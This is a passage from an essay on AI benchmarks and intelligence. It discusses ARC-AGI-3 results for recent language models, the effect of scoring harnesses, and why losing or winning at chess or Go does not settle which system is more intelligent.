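The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Chollet and Schaul had in mind. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that players must explore unfamiliar games and infer the rules and the goal without instructions. A stored opening book would not help.

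Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% under the standard conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

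Playing conditions matter here as much as they did for Deep Blue. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for Sol. People retain such thoughts automatically, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer, but the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies.

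Judging by these games, Astra learns new ones about as efficiently as people do, or more so. This is better evidence of intelligence than any chess result could be, because the games are varied and the player has to learn them during the test. It does not settle the question under Chollet's definition, because his formula divides by what a system already knows, and Astra had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it saw the first game. ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

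### When the broader system loses

Kasparov expected a machine to beat the world champion only if it could also write plays and discuss history. Language models can now do both, at least passably, but the ones tested lose to an ordinary grandmaster. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Yet Stockfish, which cannot read text, would probably beat it in nearly every game while searching 1,000 positions a move.

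If winning showed greater intelligence, that limited copy of Stockfish would be more intelligent than Sol. The Go results would also lead to a contradiction. Even a novice beats the program that beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, so each of the three would have to be more intelligent than itself.

A general system's loss can still reveal something about its abilities. Chess requires a player to keep exact track of a changing situation for a long time, and a model that proposes illegal moves late in the game has failed to do so. The same failure might cause trouble in accounting or a long programming task, but this has to be tested directly, because a model that loses track of a chessboard may still track the state of a program well.

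The loss also depends on a rule against outside help, since Game Arena gave the models no tools. A language model that can use a computer could download Stockfish and play its moves. Such a contest would be a poor test of how well the model itself plays chess. But Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence concerns achieving goals by any means, so knowing when to use an engine would count as an ability, and chess engines lack it.
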